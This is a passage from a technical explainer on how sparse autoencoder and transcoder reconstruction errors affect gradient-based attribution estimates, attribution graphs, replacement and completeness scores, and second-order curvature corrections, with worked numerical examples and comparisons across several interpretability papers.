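To check the linear estimate, they plotted the estimated effects of individual features and errors on Pythia-70M against the exact effects, using 30 inputs from a task in which a relative clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The estimates were generally good, but too small in the layer-0 MLP and the early layers of the residual stream. The check is useful because it treats errors as separate nodes, but it covers only one grammatical construction in a very small model, and the scatter plots don't show a typical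 percentage error.

### Integrated gradients

Their remedy was to average the gradient over several points between the old activation and the new one, a method called integrated gradients. For deletion, the estimate becomes

ΔJ ≈ −(1/N) Σ λ(xₖ)·ε

where the N points xₖ lie on the line from x to x̂. This approximates the exact integral from the previous section. Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points, starting at the replacement value and stopping one step short of the original. In the two-coordinate example, the ten gradients average (0.1, 2.33). This gives an estimate of 0.679, which is only 0.009 from the exact effect, whereas the one-gradient estimate was off by 0.09.

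Averaging only the two end gradients did even better in that example, but more points help when the gradient is small at both ends and large in between. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes the extreme case, in which the gradient is zero at the original activation and the one-gradient estimate is therefore zero, however large the true effect is. Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients were much more accurate in the layers where the one-gradient estimate was too small, and used them for their main experiments.

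The improvement takes a lot of compute. One pass cannot handle two nodes if one is downstream of the other, so each layer needs its own passes. With ten points and 26 residual stream SAEs, this takes 260 forward passes and 260 backward passes, or roughly 520 forward passes' worth of compute. Measuring the 1,300 effects exactly takes only two and a half times as much. On a six-token prompt there are 156 residual errors, and measuring them all exactly takes less compute than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients save more compute for features, because one pass covers every active feature at a site, whereas each site has only one error.

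To handle all 50 tokens of a layer in one pass, the analyst has to change the tokens' errors together. Each token's estimate then includes interactions with the other errors in the layer, so it can differ from the effect of deleting that token's error alone.

For swaps, Venhoff and colleagues use a method that takes less compute. They average the gradients from the original prompt and the matched prompt, which takes two backward passes for the whole network. This is not quite the trapezoidal rule for a single site, because every activation differs in the second run, not just the one under study. They cite Michael Hanna and colleagues, who found that the method performs about as well as integrated gradients when the prompts differ only in small, specific ways. That finding concerns connections between components, so it is only indirect evidence about SAE errors.

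The one-gradient estimate remains common. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, applied it to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. Their prompts listed several examples of a task, such as pairs of antonyms, and they first defined J using only the last answer. Task-relevant features then often had strongly negative estimated effects on the earlier examples. They suspected that gradients were fading as they passed back through the network, or that the model was mostly copying earlier answers, so they redefined J to include every answer except the first. They observed the problem for features, but the estimate for an error uses the same λ and would be vulnerable to it too.

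### Which errors do the most damage

Marks and colleagues test a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance survives. They call this faithfulness:

F = (J_circuit − J_empty) / (J_full − J_empty)

J_full is measured on the intact model and J_empty on a model with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the intact model, and 0 means it does no better than the model with every node averaged.

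Circuits that included the errors recovered most of the models' performance with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the residual stream errors did the most damage, and without them the circuits stayed much less faithful however many features they contained.

That test replaces errors with their averages, but Marks and colleagues' evaluation of the Pythia-70M SAEs shows a similar pattern when errors are deleted. Deletion raised the loss by 0.01–0.05 for attention outputs, 0.06–0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.24–0.58 for the residual stream. Even among the MLP SAEs, unexplained variance predicted the increase poorly. The layer 2 SAE left just 1% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss by 0.11, while the layer 1 SAE left 15% unexplained and raised it by 0.06.

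The errors alone are not enough for the model to do the task, though. When Marks and colleagues removed a few of the most important features and left every error in place, the model could no longer do it.

Marks and colleagues found that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* warns that another common measure, faithfulness for a given number of nodes, gives bad SAEs better scores. A worse SAE leaves more information in the error, but the error counts as one node however much it contains, so the circuit looks smaller. The project avoided this problem by leaving out error nodes and using only a few SAEs, spaced about ten layers apart.

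### Residual stream errors in Gemma-2 2B

Kutsyk, Hua and colleagues (2025) made the most direct check of the estimate on a larger model in *What is the functional role of SAE errors*. They studied Gemma-2 2B on sentence openings such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". They did the work at AI Safety Camp, a research program for people entering the field, and describe their results as preliminary.

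They compared the one-gradient swap estimate with the exact swap effect for the residual stream error at each layer, at the words "that" and "hate". The two were almost perfectly correlated. This is encouraging because residual stream errors do the most damage, but the check covers only one task, one model and two token positions. They chose those positions because the errors with the largest estimated effects were concentrated there, so the comparison would have left out any important error at another position that the estimate missed.

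They also preferred the simple estimate to integrated gradients partly because the early-layer errors had very small estimated effects. This argument is circular on its own, because the estimates would also be small if the method underestimated the effects. The comparison with exact effects is the stronger justification.

Kutsyk and colleagues found a problem with average faithfulness when they examined individual prompts. Some values were far outside the range from 0 to 1, and most of these came from prompts on which the model's verb prediction was uncertain. On those prompts J_full was close to J_empty, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number near zero. When they kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts with J_full above 4, the average faithfulness of a circuit with about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost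 completely on the rest.

Marks and colleagues define faithfulness using averages of J over the dataset, so they divide only once and avoid most of this instability. But the resulting score may not show that a circuit works on some prompts and fails on others.

**Restoring features after removing errors.** A gradient estimate gives an error's total effect on J but doesn't show how the error produces that effect through later layers. Kutsyk and colleagues noticed that, in the circuit Marks and colleagues had published for this task, the strongest error, at layer 17, fed into a layer-18 feature for plural subjects, and that the errors' estimated effects dropped sharply after layer 18. They suspected that the earlier errors held partial results that the model was still assembling into features an SAE could represent.

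To test this, they set the residual stream errors at the last token to their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored about 25 of the most important features around layers 18 and 19, with the errors still at their averages, and faithfulness rose to about 0.75–0.85. When they set the errors to zero instead and restored 100 features, faithfulness reached 1.0.

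We would expect this if the errors affected the verb mainly through those features, but it does not prove that they did. The errors could also act through a separate route that the restored features made unnecessary. Or the errors may have held little information about the subject, and removing them simply gave later layers an unfamiliar input they could not process properly. The swap results count against this last explanation, because inserting the matched sentence's errors pushed the model toward the other form of the verb, so the errors must have contained some information about grammatical number.

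Removing errors in groups gave less clear results. Averaging out the errors in layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3. For blocks of eight layers, removing the errors did more damage than removing sets of features with a larger total estimated effect, which suggests that the estimates did not predict joint damage well. But the test is imperfect because the estimates were for swaps while the experiment used averages, and because later components can compensate for removals. Kutsyk and colleagues considered the results too noisy to be strong evidence.

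### Why a good ranking can come with poor sizes

A correlation coefficient ignores scale. If four errors have true effects of 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 2, and the estimates are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is half the true effect. Kutsyk and colleagues state that they use "good approximation" to mean a tight correlation, not a small absolute difference. They also noticed stretches where the estimate barely changed from one layer to the next while the exact effect varied.

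This pattern is plausible because different errors often affect J through the same later steps. If many of them act through the same few features, and J responds to those features more strongly than the gradient predicts, all of the estimates will be too small by a similar factor and their order will stay the same. The order is less reliable when the factor varies. Marks and colleagues found underestimates mainly in early layers, so an early error could rank below a later one that matters less. Comparisons within a layer are probably more reliable than those across layers.

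Some uses require accurate effect sizes as well as an accurate ranking. For one of their Pythia-70M circuits, Marks and colleagues kept only nodes with an average estimated effect above 0.1. That threshold would exclude an error in an early layer with a true effect of 0.15 and an estimate of 0.08, even if the ranking were perfect.

Adding up the estimates is even riskier, particularly in the residual stream. If the SAEs at layers 10, 11 and 12 all miss the same piece of information, that information appears in all three errors. Each estimate may correctly predict that deleting its error alone would lower J by 0.5, but adding them gives a drop of 1.5, which counts the loss of the same information three times.

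## Error nodes in attribution graphs

−λ·ε estimates the total effect of deleting an error, summed over every path from the error to the output. An attribution graph splits this total by path, showing which features an error contributes to and what those features affect in turn. To make the split possible, researchers use a simplified copy of the network that lacks some of the original's responses. They also use the graphs to score replacement models, and these scores are easily mistaken for predictions of how much the errors change the output.

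### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues draw each graph from the local replacement model, in which transcoder features replace every MLP, errors are constant, and attention patterns and normalization factors are frozen at their values from the original run. Attention still copies information between tokens, but in fixed proportions. Normalization divides each vector by a saved number instead of recomputing the vector's size.

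Both operations are now linear, so if an earlier component's output doubles, its direct contribution to anything later doubles too. Only the features are still nonlinear. Each feature takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, called its preactivation, and compares it with a threshold. Above the threshold the feature's activation equals the preactivation, and below it the activation is zero. (This rule is called JumpReLU.)

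The local replacement model matches the original network on the prompt it was built for, but the two may work differently. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere. They also perturbed both networks to see how far the two diverge, which a later section covers.

The same construction works with per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses them to build graphs for Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts the method to FLUX.1, an image generator that processes image patches and prompt text in two parallel streams.

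### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (their initial vectors), the active features, the errors, and the logits of the most likely next tokens. An edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. A direct contribution can travel along the residual stream and through frozen attention, but not through another feature.

The edge from an error to a target t depends on three things. One is the error vector ε. Another is the target's input vector wₜ, which is the set of weights in the target's weighted sum. The third is the frozen Jacobian F, a matrix that carries wₜ back from the target's layer and token to the error's layer and token. The edge is their product:

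A(ε → t) = εᵀ F wₜ

The vector F wₜ is the gradient of the target's preactivation with respect to the activation at the error's location, with the attention patterns, normalization factors and later MLP outputs held fixed. An edge is therefore another gradient-times-error product, with the target's preactivation as the quantity of interest. It has no minus sign because it measures the error's contribution rather than the change from deleting the error.

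F is a sum over paths, each with one step per layer. A step either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's weights and by the saved attention proportion. For example, suppose one token has an error ε = (1, −2), and a feature with input vector (3, 1) reads the stream at the next token. If the only path between them goes through a head that copies vectors unchanged and gives the earlier token an attention proportion of 0.4, then the edge, ignoring normalization, is 0.4 × (1 × 3 − 2 × 1) = 0.4.

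If the target is a logit, wₜ comes from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* subtracts the average of that matrix's vectors over the whole vocabulary, so the target becomes the token's logit minus the average logit. This is sensible because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If J is the difference between two logits, an analyst can subtract one token's vector from the other's. The documentation for PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building these graphs, includes a demonstration of such custom targets.

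The other edges have the same form, with ε replaced by the embedding vector for an embedding, and by the activation multiplied by the output direction for a feature. A cross-layer feature adds up one such term for each layer it writes to before the target.

**Why the edges add up.** The residual stream that a feature reads is a sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier attention steps and MLPs have added. Each MLP output is itself a sum of feature contributions, a constant bias and the error. Frozen attention and normalization are linear, so they carry each term forward separately. The target's preactivation hₜ is then

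hₜ = bₜ + Σ A(s → t)

where the sum runs over every source node s that comes before the target, and bₜ collects the constant biases. Ameisen and colleagues describe the preactivation simply as the sum of its incoming edges. Mazur and colleagues write out the constant in full and make a deliberate choice about the transcoder's output bias. They put it in bₜ, so that the error nodes contain only what the transcoder failed to predict. Counting the bias as part of the error would give the same total, but it would change the apparent size of the errors without changing the transcoder.

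The sum is exact only if the graph includes every edge. Mazur and colleagues dropped contributions smaller than 0.001 to save memory and time. The sum of the remaining edges differed from the correct total by a median of 6.5% for features in the image stream and 4.2% for features in the text stream.

A single backward pass from a target gives F wₜ at every earlier layer and token, and therefore all of that target's incoming edges. But each target needs its own pass, and a graph can have thousands of targets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features, and a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. Mazur and colleagues allow up to 1,000 backward passes, and their graphs take about 40 minutes each. Computing only −λ·ε for each error takes one backward pass in total, so a graph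 is worth the extra compute only if the analyst needs to know the routes by which errors reach the output.

The sign convention also varies. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* writes the error as the reconstruction minus the true output, the reverse of ε here. The constant added to restore the original output must be the true output minus the reconstruction, so anyone combining formulas from different papers should check which difference the code adds.

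### How the frozen gradient differs from the full gradient

Attribution patching uses the full gradient λ, which accounts for how every later component responds to a small change. The frozen gradient leaves out changes in the attention patterns, the normalization factors, and the outputs of later MLPs.

The graph includes the MLP response in another form, as paths with several edges. If an error raises a feature at layer 12 and that feature raises the logit, the graph has an edge from the error to the feature and another from the feature to the logit. The sum of all signed paths from an error to a logit is the error's total contribution in the local replacement model, to first order. This total can differ from λ·ε because the graph replaces the real MLPs' responses with those of the features, holds later errors constant, and still omits the responses of attention and normalization.

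A small example shows how much normalization can matter. Let the final residual stream be x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and let the logit be the first coordinate of x divided by that length, or 0.6. Suppose an earlier MLP's error contributed ε = (0.6, 0.8) to this vector. Deleting the error leaves (2.4, 3.2), which has length 4, so the logit is still 2.4/4 = 0.6. The full gradient is perpendicular to ε, so it correctly predicts no change. The frozen gradient, which holds the length at 5, is (0.2, 0) and predicts a fall of 0.12. Real errors rarely point exactly along the residual stream, but any component that does will cause the same kind of mistake.

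*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) also notes that the full gradient can be close to zero at the original activation even when the true effect is large. This can't happen along a single edge of an attribution graph, because the target's preactivation is a linear function of the error. But the edge is exact only for the simplified network, and removing the nonlinear responses doesn't make it a more accurate estimate for the original network. A later section covers the drawbacks of freezing attention.

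### Why error nodes have no inputs

The local replacement model stores each error as a constant. No feature or embedding can change it, so error nodes have no incoming edges.

The error has causes in the original network, because the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction both depend on earlier activations. Tracing the error back to earlier layers by differentiating it would send the gradient through the original MLP, whose hard-to-interpret neurons the transcoder was meant to replace, and the result would no longer be exact. Ameisen and colleagues instead leave the error untraced and describe error nodes as inputs that "pop out of nowhere".

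An explanation that reaches an error node therefore ends there. The clearest example is the scrambled malware request mentioned earlier, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the assistant's turn, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out how the model recognized that the request was harmful.

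The result was unsurprising because such text is unlike most of the CLT's training data. This makes the example more worrying for safety work, where the interesting prompts are often unusual. The edges from the error nodes still show which layers and tokens contributed to the refusal features and whether each contribution was positive or negative, but they don't show what information the errors contained.

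Error nodes are also a problem on ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues reviewed several groups' work on open models and reported that error nodes are in many cases too common for researchers to trace the important circuits.

### A worked graph

A five-node graph can show how an error's contribution differs from its share of influence. The graph has one embedding, two errors (R1 and R2), one feature and one logit. The embedding contributes 3 to the feature and R1 contributes 1. The feature contributes 3 to the logit and R2 contributes −1. All biases are zero.

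The feature's preactivation is 3 + 1 = 4. If its threshold is below 4, its activation is also 4. The logit is 3 − 1 = 2.

R2 has a direct edge to the logit, so its contribution is −1. R1 acts through the feature, which has an activation of 4 and contributes 3 to the logit, or 0.75 per unit. R1 supplies one of the four units, so its contribution is +0.75. The embedding supplies the other three, so it contributes 3 × 0.75 = 2.25. The three contributions add up to 2.

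Together the errors contribute 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so deleting both should raise the logit to 2.25. Rerunning the graph confirms this. Without R1, the feature's activation is 3, which contributes 2.25 to the logit, and R2 no longer subtracts anything.

This calculation assumes that the feature stays above its threshold. If the threshold were 3.5, deleting R1 would lower the preactivation to 3 and switch the feature off. The logit would then fall to 0 instead of rising to 2.25. The edges would be the same with either threshold, because they describe the network only as it was on the original prompt.

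### From contributions to influence

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges, which is too many to inspect in full. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose which nodes to keep by ranking them with a measure of influence that ignores signs and units.

They first take the absolute value of every edge. They then divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. In the worked graph, the embedding supplies 3/4 of the feature's input and R1 supplies 1/4. The feature supplies 3/4 of the logit's input and R2 supplies 1/4. Let A be the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (It has nothing to do with the matrix A in the earlier linear systems.)

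A holds the strength of every path with one edge. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all paths with two edges, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a finite number of terms because the graph has no loops. In the worked graph, A² has only two nonzero entries, which are the embedding's influence on the logit, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, and R1's influence, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. There are no longer paths. If a graph has several logits, Ameisen and colleagues average the corresponding rows of B, weighted by the probability of each token.

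| Source | Signed contribution to the logit | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 2.25 | 0.5625 |
| R1 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| R2 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

The influences of the embeddings and errors always add up to 1, because every path back from the logit ends at an embedding or an error. The **replacement score** is the total influence of the embeddings. In the worked graph it is 0.5625, and the errors have the remaining 0.4375.

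The **completeness score** averages, over all nodes with inputs, the share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the worked graph, errors supply a quarter of the feature's input and a quarter of the logit's, so completeness is 0.75 however we weight the two nodes. This score is more lenient than the replacement score. A path that passes through five well-explained features before reaching an error adds nothing to the replacement score, but all five features raise the completeness score.

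Both scores depend on conventions. Ameisen and colleagues mention that one can set negative edges to zero instead of taking absolute values. In the worked graph, this would remove R2 and raise the replacement score to 0.75 and completeness to 0.875, although the network and its errors would be unchanged. Completeness also depends on which nodes are averaged. If the average included embeddings and errors, counted as fully explained because no errors lead into them, the original graph's completeness would be 0.84 instead of 0.75.

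### Why the two scores can diverge

Picture a walk that starts at the logit and moves backwards, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends when it reaches an embedding or an error, and the replacement score is the probability that it ends at an embedding. If N is the average number of steps in such a walk, then

1 − replacement = N × (1 − completeness)

provided that completeness averages only over nodes with inputs. In the worked graph, every walk takes one step and three quarters of them take a second, so N = 1.75. Multiplying this by 0.25 gives the error influence of 0.4375.

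The relation helps explain a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues. They built two graphs of their 18-layer model for the same example, in which the model predicts the word "telephone" in text from the US patent office. The replacement score was 0.61 and completeness was 0.80 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.37 and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders. If their completeness score uses the average above, the walks have about 1.95 steps in the cross-layer graph and about 2.9 in the per-layer graph. Errors supply nearly the same share of the inputs in both graphs, but the longer walks in the per-layer graph have more chances to reach an error node.

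Their path-length measurements on another prompt, an analogy between countries and capitals, support the same conclusion. The average path from an embedding to the logit had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. One per-layer path ran through seven Copenhagen-related features in a row, a chain that the cross-layer transcoder represented with features at layer 1.

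Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the original model may strengthen its representation of Copenhagen step by step, with help from features for Denmark. If so, the cross-layer graph omits a real mechanism even though it gets the better replacement score.

### Scores on other models

The scores for the patent example come from a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged scores over 260 prompts and found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the largest improvement. Adding features also helped considerably, with diminishing returns.

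| Model | Replacement | Completeness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, cross-layer, one prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| 18-layer model, per-layer, one prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 | Ameisen and colleagues |
| GPT-2, per-layer with skip connections | 0.723 | not given | Lindsey and colleagues |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | *CLT-Forge* |

The 2026 figures from *CLT-Forge* are the highest in the table, but they do not show that newer transcoders are better, because the models are smaller than many that researchers want to study, and the prompts and the number of active features differ. Scores also vary between individual graphs. The example graph in *CLT-Forge* for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77. Zhuo and colleagues measured a score of 0.617 for a larger open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which is close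 to the patent example's 0.61.

Pruning also changes the scores, even though the transcoder's reconstruction error stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues remove less influential nodes to make a graph readable, and they count the removed nodes as errors. On a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with light pruning (236 nodes), 0.70 with their default setting (55 nodes), and 0.58 with only 27 nodes.

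Lindsey and colleagues calculate the pruned score by adding each removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and token before taking absolute values. If a removed feature contributes +2 to a target and that error node contributes −2, the combined error node contributes nothing to the target, so removing the feature can improve the score.

Neuronpedia, a website where researchers build and annotate graphs, uses the same names for narrower scores. According to the glossary in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), Neuronpedia's scores for a simplified graph count only the features that the analyst has grouped. A low score can therefore mean that the analyst left out many features, even if the transcoder reconstructed the activations well.

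Mazur and colleagues instead report signed shares. For each of 86 target features in the image generator, they summed the signed edges from error nodes and divided the sum by the target's preactivation minus its constant part. The average share was 19% overall, 3.5% for targets in the text stream and 30% for those in the image stream. These shares have a more direct meaning than influence because they are fractions of a real quantity. However, they are not comparable with the scores above, because errors with opposite signs cancel, the shares cover only the last step into each target, and the error nodes include features that the search did not have the budget to trace further.

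### Why the scores do not predict a change in output

Changing one sign in the worked graph changes the effect of the errors but not the scores. If R2 contributes +1 to the logit instead of −1, the logit is 4, and deleting both errors lowers it by 1.75 to 2.25. In the original graph, deleting them raised the logit by 0.25. The replacement score is still 0.5625 and completeness is still 0.75, because the absolute values of the edges are the same.

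The scores also don't measure the size of the effect. If both edges into the logit were ten times larger, deleting the errors would raise the logit by 2.5 instead of 0.25. Neither score would change, because each node's inputs add up to 1 however much the node moves the output.

The same separation appears in the fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 described earlier. The KL divergence between the fully replaced model and the original fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. This experiment replaced every MLP at once, so it doesn't measure the effect of deleting any single error. But if the replacement score tracked the damage that errors do to the output, it should have improved.

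Skip connections similarly improved reconstruction on GPT-2 but not the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a skip connection passes on whatever is in its input, including errors from earlier layers. Reconstruction error counts all of this in the transcoder's favor, because the MLP's true output also depends on those parts of the input. The replacement score counts only the part that came from features.

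Influence gives some information about causal effects. Ameisen and colleagues deleted features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence on another feature and the relative change in that second feature after the deletion. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test and compared influence with the measured effects only by correlation, because the effects have units and influence does not. Both tests deleted features, so they are only indirect evidence about errors. An error vector can point in directions that no feature represents, and the network may respond differently when it is removed.

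The replacement and completeness scores measure shares of path strength. They help an analyst judge how much of a graph can be traced back to the prompt, or compare two transcoders on the same model and prompts. A replacement score of 0.61 does not mean that the errors account for 39% of the logit, or that deleting them would change it by 39%. Estimating either effect requires signed quantities in units of J, from the graph's signed paths or from −λ·ε in the original network.

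## How curvature in the rest of the network spoils the linear estimate

Attribution graphs use a simplified network that is mostly linear. The estimate −λ·ε keeps the original network but assumes that J changes linearly as the error shrinks to zero. Attention, normalization and the later MLPs all make that change nonlinear. How much this matters depends on the error's length and direction. Most measurements so far cover attention heads, neurons and single features rather than whole error vectors.

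### The first term the estimate leaves out

Deleting the error at one site changes the activation by δ = −ε. A Taylor expansion around the original activation x gives

J(x + δ) − J(x) = λ·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the gradient-weighted estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives how fast each coordinate of the gradient changes with each coordinate of the activation. δᵀHδ is the curvature of J along δ. In the earlier example with J = 0.1x₁ + x₂², half of this curvature is 0.09, exactly the amount that the linear estimate missed. Most functions also have a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the error's length.

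The linear estimate is too low when the curvature is positive and too high when it is negative. The estimate grows in proportion to the error's length, but the second-order term it leaves out grows with the square of that length. An estimate that is 2% off for a short error would therefore be about 20% off for an error ten times as long in the same direction, ignoring higher-order terms.

### Saturation and cancellation

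The linear estimate does worst where the gradient is close to zero but the true effect is large. Softmax, the function that turns an attention head's scores into proportions, can cause this because it flattens out when one score is far ahead. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and let J be the proportion on the first. If the first token's score is ahead by 6, J is 0.9975. If that whole lead comes from a reconstruction error, deleting the error makes the scores equal, and J falls by 0.498 to 0.5. But the gradient at a lead of 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.015, which is more than 30 times too small.

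Normalization can flatten out too. If the residual stream at one token is (5, 1), and J is the first coordinate divided by the vector's length, then J is 0.981. The gradient of J with respect to the original first coordinate is 0.0075, so the linear estimate is that deleting an error of (3, 0) lowers J by 0.023. Deleting it actually lowers J by 0.086, nearly four times as much.

Some choices of J make every linear estimate zero. One is the KL divergence between the original and altered outputs, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. This divergence is zero when nothing has changed and is never negative, so the original run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Estimating how much an error changes the whole output distribution therefore requires at least the second-order term.

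Cancellation causes a different kind of failure. Suppose that deleting an error raises J by 1 through the residual stream and lowers it by an estimated 0.95 through a later attention head, for a net estimate of 0.05. If the head actually lowers J by only 0.85, the true net effect is 0.15, so a mistake of 0.1 in the head's estimated effect makes the net estimate a third of the true value.

### Why local curvature is a poor guide

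Syed and colleagues found early evidence of this problem when they compared gradient estimates with exact effects for connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which they interpreted as a sign that the estimates were about twice as large as they should be. Noise in the estimates would also flatten the line, so the slope alone is weak evidence of overestimation. But when they gradually moved the worst outlier's activation from its old value to its new one, J rose quickly and then leveled off, so the initial gradient did overestimate the effect there.

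The estimate in the softmax example was too small, as Marks and colleagues also found for estimates in early layers. No fixed multiplier can correct both underestimates and overestimates.

To find the source of the curvature, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the second derivative of a neuron's own activation function, which is easy to compute, with the curvature of J with respect to the neuron's input, which includes the response of everything downstream. Across three model families, the curvature of J was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates gave errors of more than 750%, much worse than leaving them uncorrected.

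A reconstruction error in the residual stream or in an MLP's output is a vector added to the stream. It has no activation function of its own, so there is no local curvature to use. All the curvature in its effect on the model's output comes from later components.

### A reliability score

Zhang and Wang divide the first omitted term by the estimate itself to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|λ·δ|)

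A score of 0.1 means the omitted term is a tenth of the estimate. At a score of 1, the term is large enough to double or cancel the estimate. The softmax example has a score of about 3, so we would be right to distrust that estimate.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Flagging every estimate with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were more than 50% off. But it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad estimate scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, was 0.70. When they sorted components into quarters by the size of the perturbation or of the true effect, the AUROC was above 0.97 in every quarter except the lowest, so the score is most reliable for the components that an analyst is likely to care about.

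The score measures curvature only at the starting point, so it can miss bends farther away. Let J be the output of a ReLU whose input is 2, and suppose deleting an error lowers the input by 5. The linear estimate of the change in J is −5 and the true change is −2, but the score is zero because the second derivative at the starting point is zero. The theory behind the score rules out this case by assuming smooth functions such as GELU, but a smooth function that is almost straight at first and bends sharply later can cause the same problem.

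### Correcting the estimate

The most direct correction is to add the second term. For one token's residual stream in Gemma-2-2B, H has more than five million entries, but the analyst needs only the curvature along δ. A Hessian-vector product gives this without ever constructing H:

1. Run the model and backpropagate J to get the gradient λ at the site. Keep a record of the backward pass so that it can itself be differentiated.
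2. Compute λ·δ, treating δ as a constant, and backpropagate this number to the same site. The result is the vector Hδ.
3. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it, and add it to the linear estimate.

This takes one forward pass and two backward passes. It works well when the second term accounts for most of the mistake, but it can overshoot when δ is long, because a quadratic fitted at the starting point keeps bending after the true curve has straightened out. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps of s = δ/K. At each step they

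1. run the model with the activation at its current value,
2. compute the gradient g and the product Hs there,
3. add g·s + ½ s·Hs to a running total, and
4. move the activation by s.

K steps take K forward passes and 2K backward passes. As long as the third derivatives are well behaved, the leftover error falls in proportion to 1/K². For the softmax example the results are:

| Method | Estimated change in J |
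|---|---|
| One gradient | −0.015 |
| One gradient and one Hessian term | −0.059 |
| Five steps | −0.488 |
| Exact | −0.498 |

The single Hessian term barely helps because the curvature is also small at the starting point. Taking five steps works because the later steps start where softmax is no longer flat.

One exact deletion takes a single forward pass, which is less compute than any of these corrections, so the corrections save compute only if one Hessian-vector product serves many sites. Zhang and Wang describe handling all the components together and splitting the resulting product into a part for each. On Pythia-410M this took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for the gradient estimates alone.

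Each part then includes interactions with the changes at other sites. For example, let J = xy, with x = y = 2 and an error of 1 in each. The linear estimate for deleting the error in x is −2, which is exact if y stays fixed. The shared product adds 0.5, which makes the estimate wrong because the product is computed as if the error in y were deleted too. The two corrected estimates are −1.5 each and add up to −3, the correct effect of deleting both errors. The shared correction is therefore better suited to estimating the effect of a joint deletion than to ranking the errors by their separate effects.

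*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes a variant that randomly keeps or flips the sign of each site's change before computing the product. Over many repetitions, the interactions between sites cancel on average, while each site's own curvature stays the same because it does not depend on the sign. Strong interactions make the average noisy, and each repetition requires another product.

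Zhang and Wang tested the corrections on models with up to 9 billion parameters. In one task, the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". In another, it completes a factual statement. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

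| Model and task | One gradient | One Hessian step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the changes in activation were too large for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. Using three or more steps removed this added error, but the five-step estimate was only modestly better than the uncorrected one.

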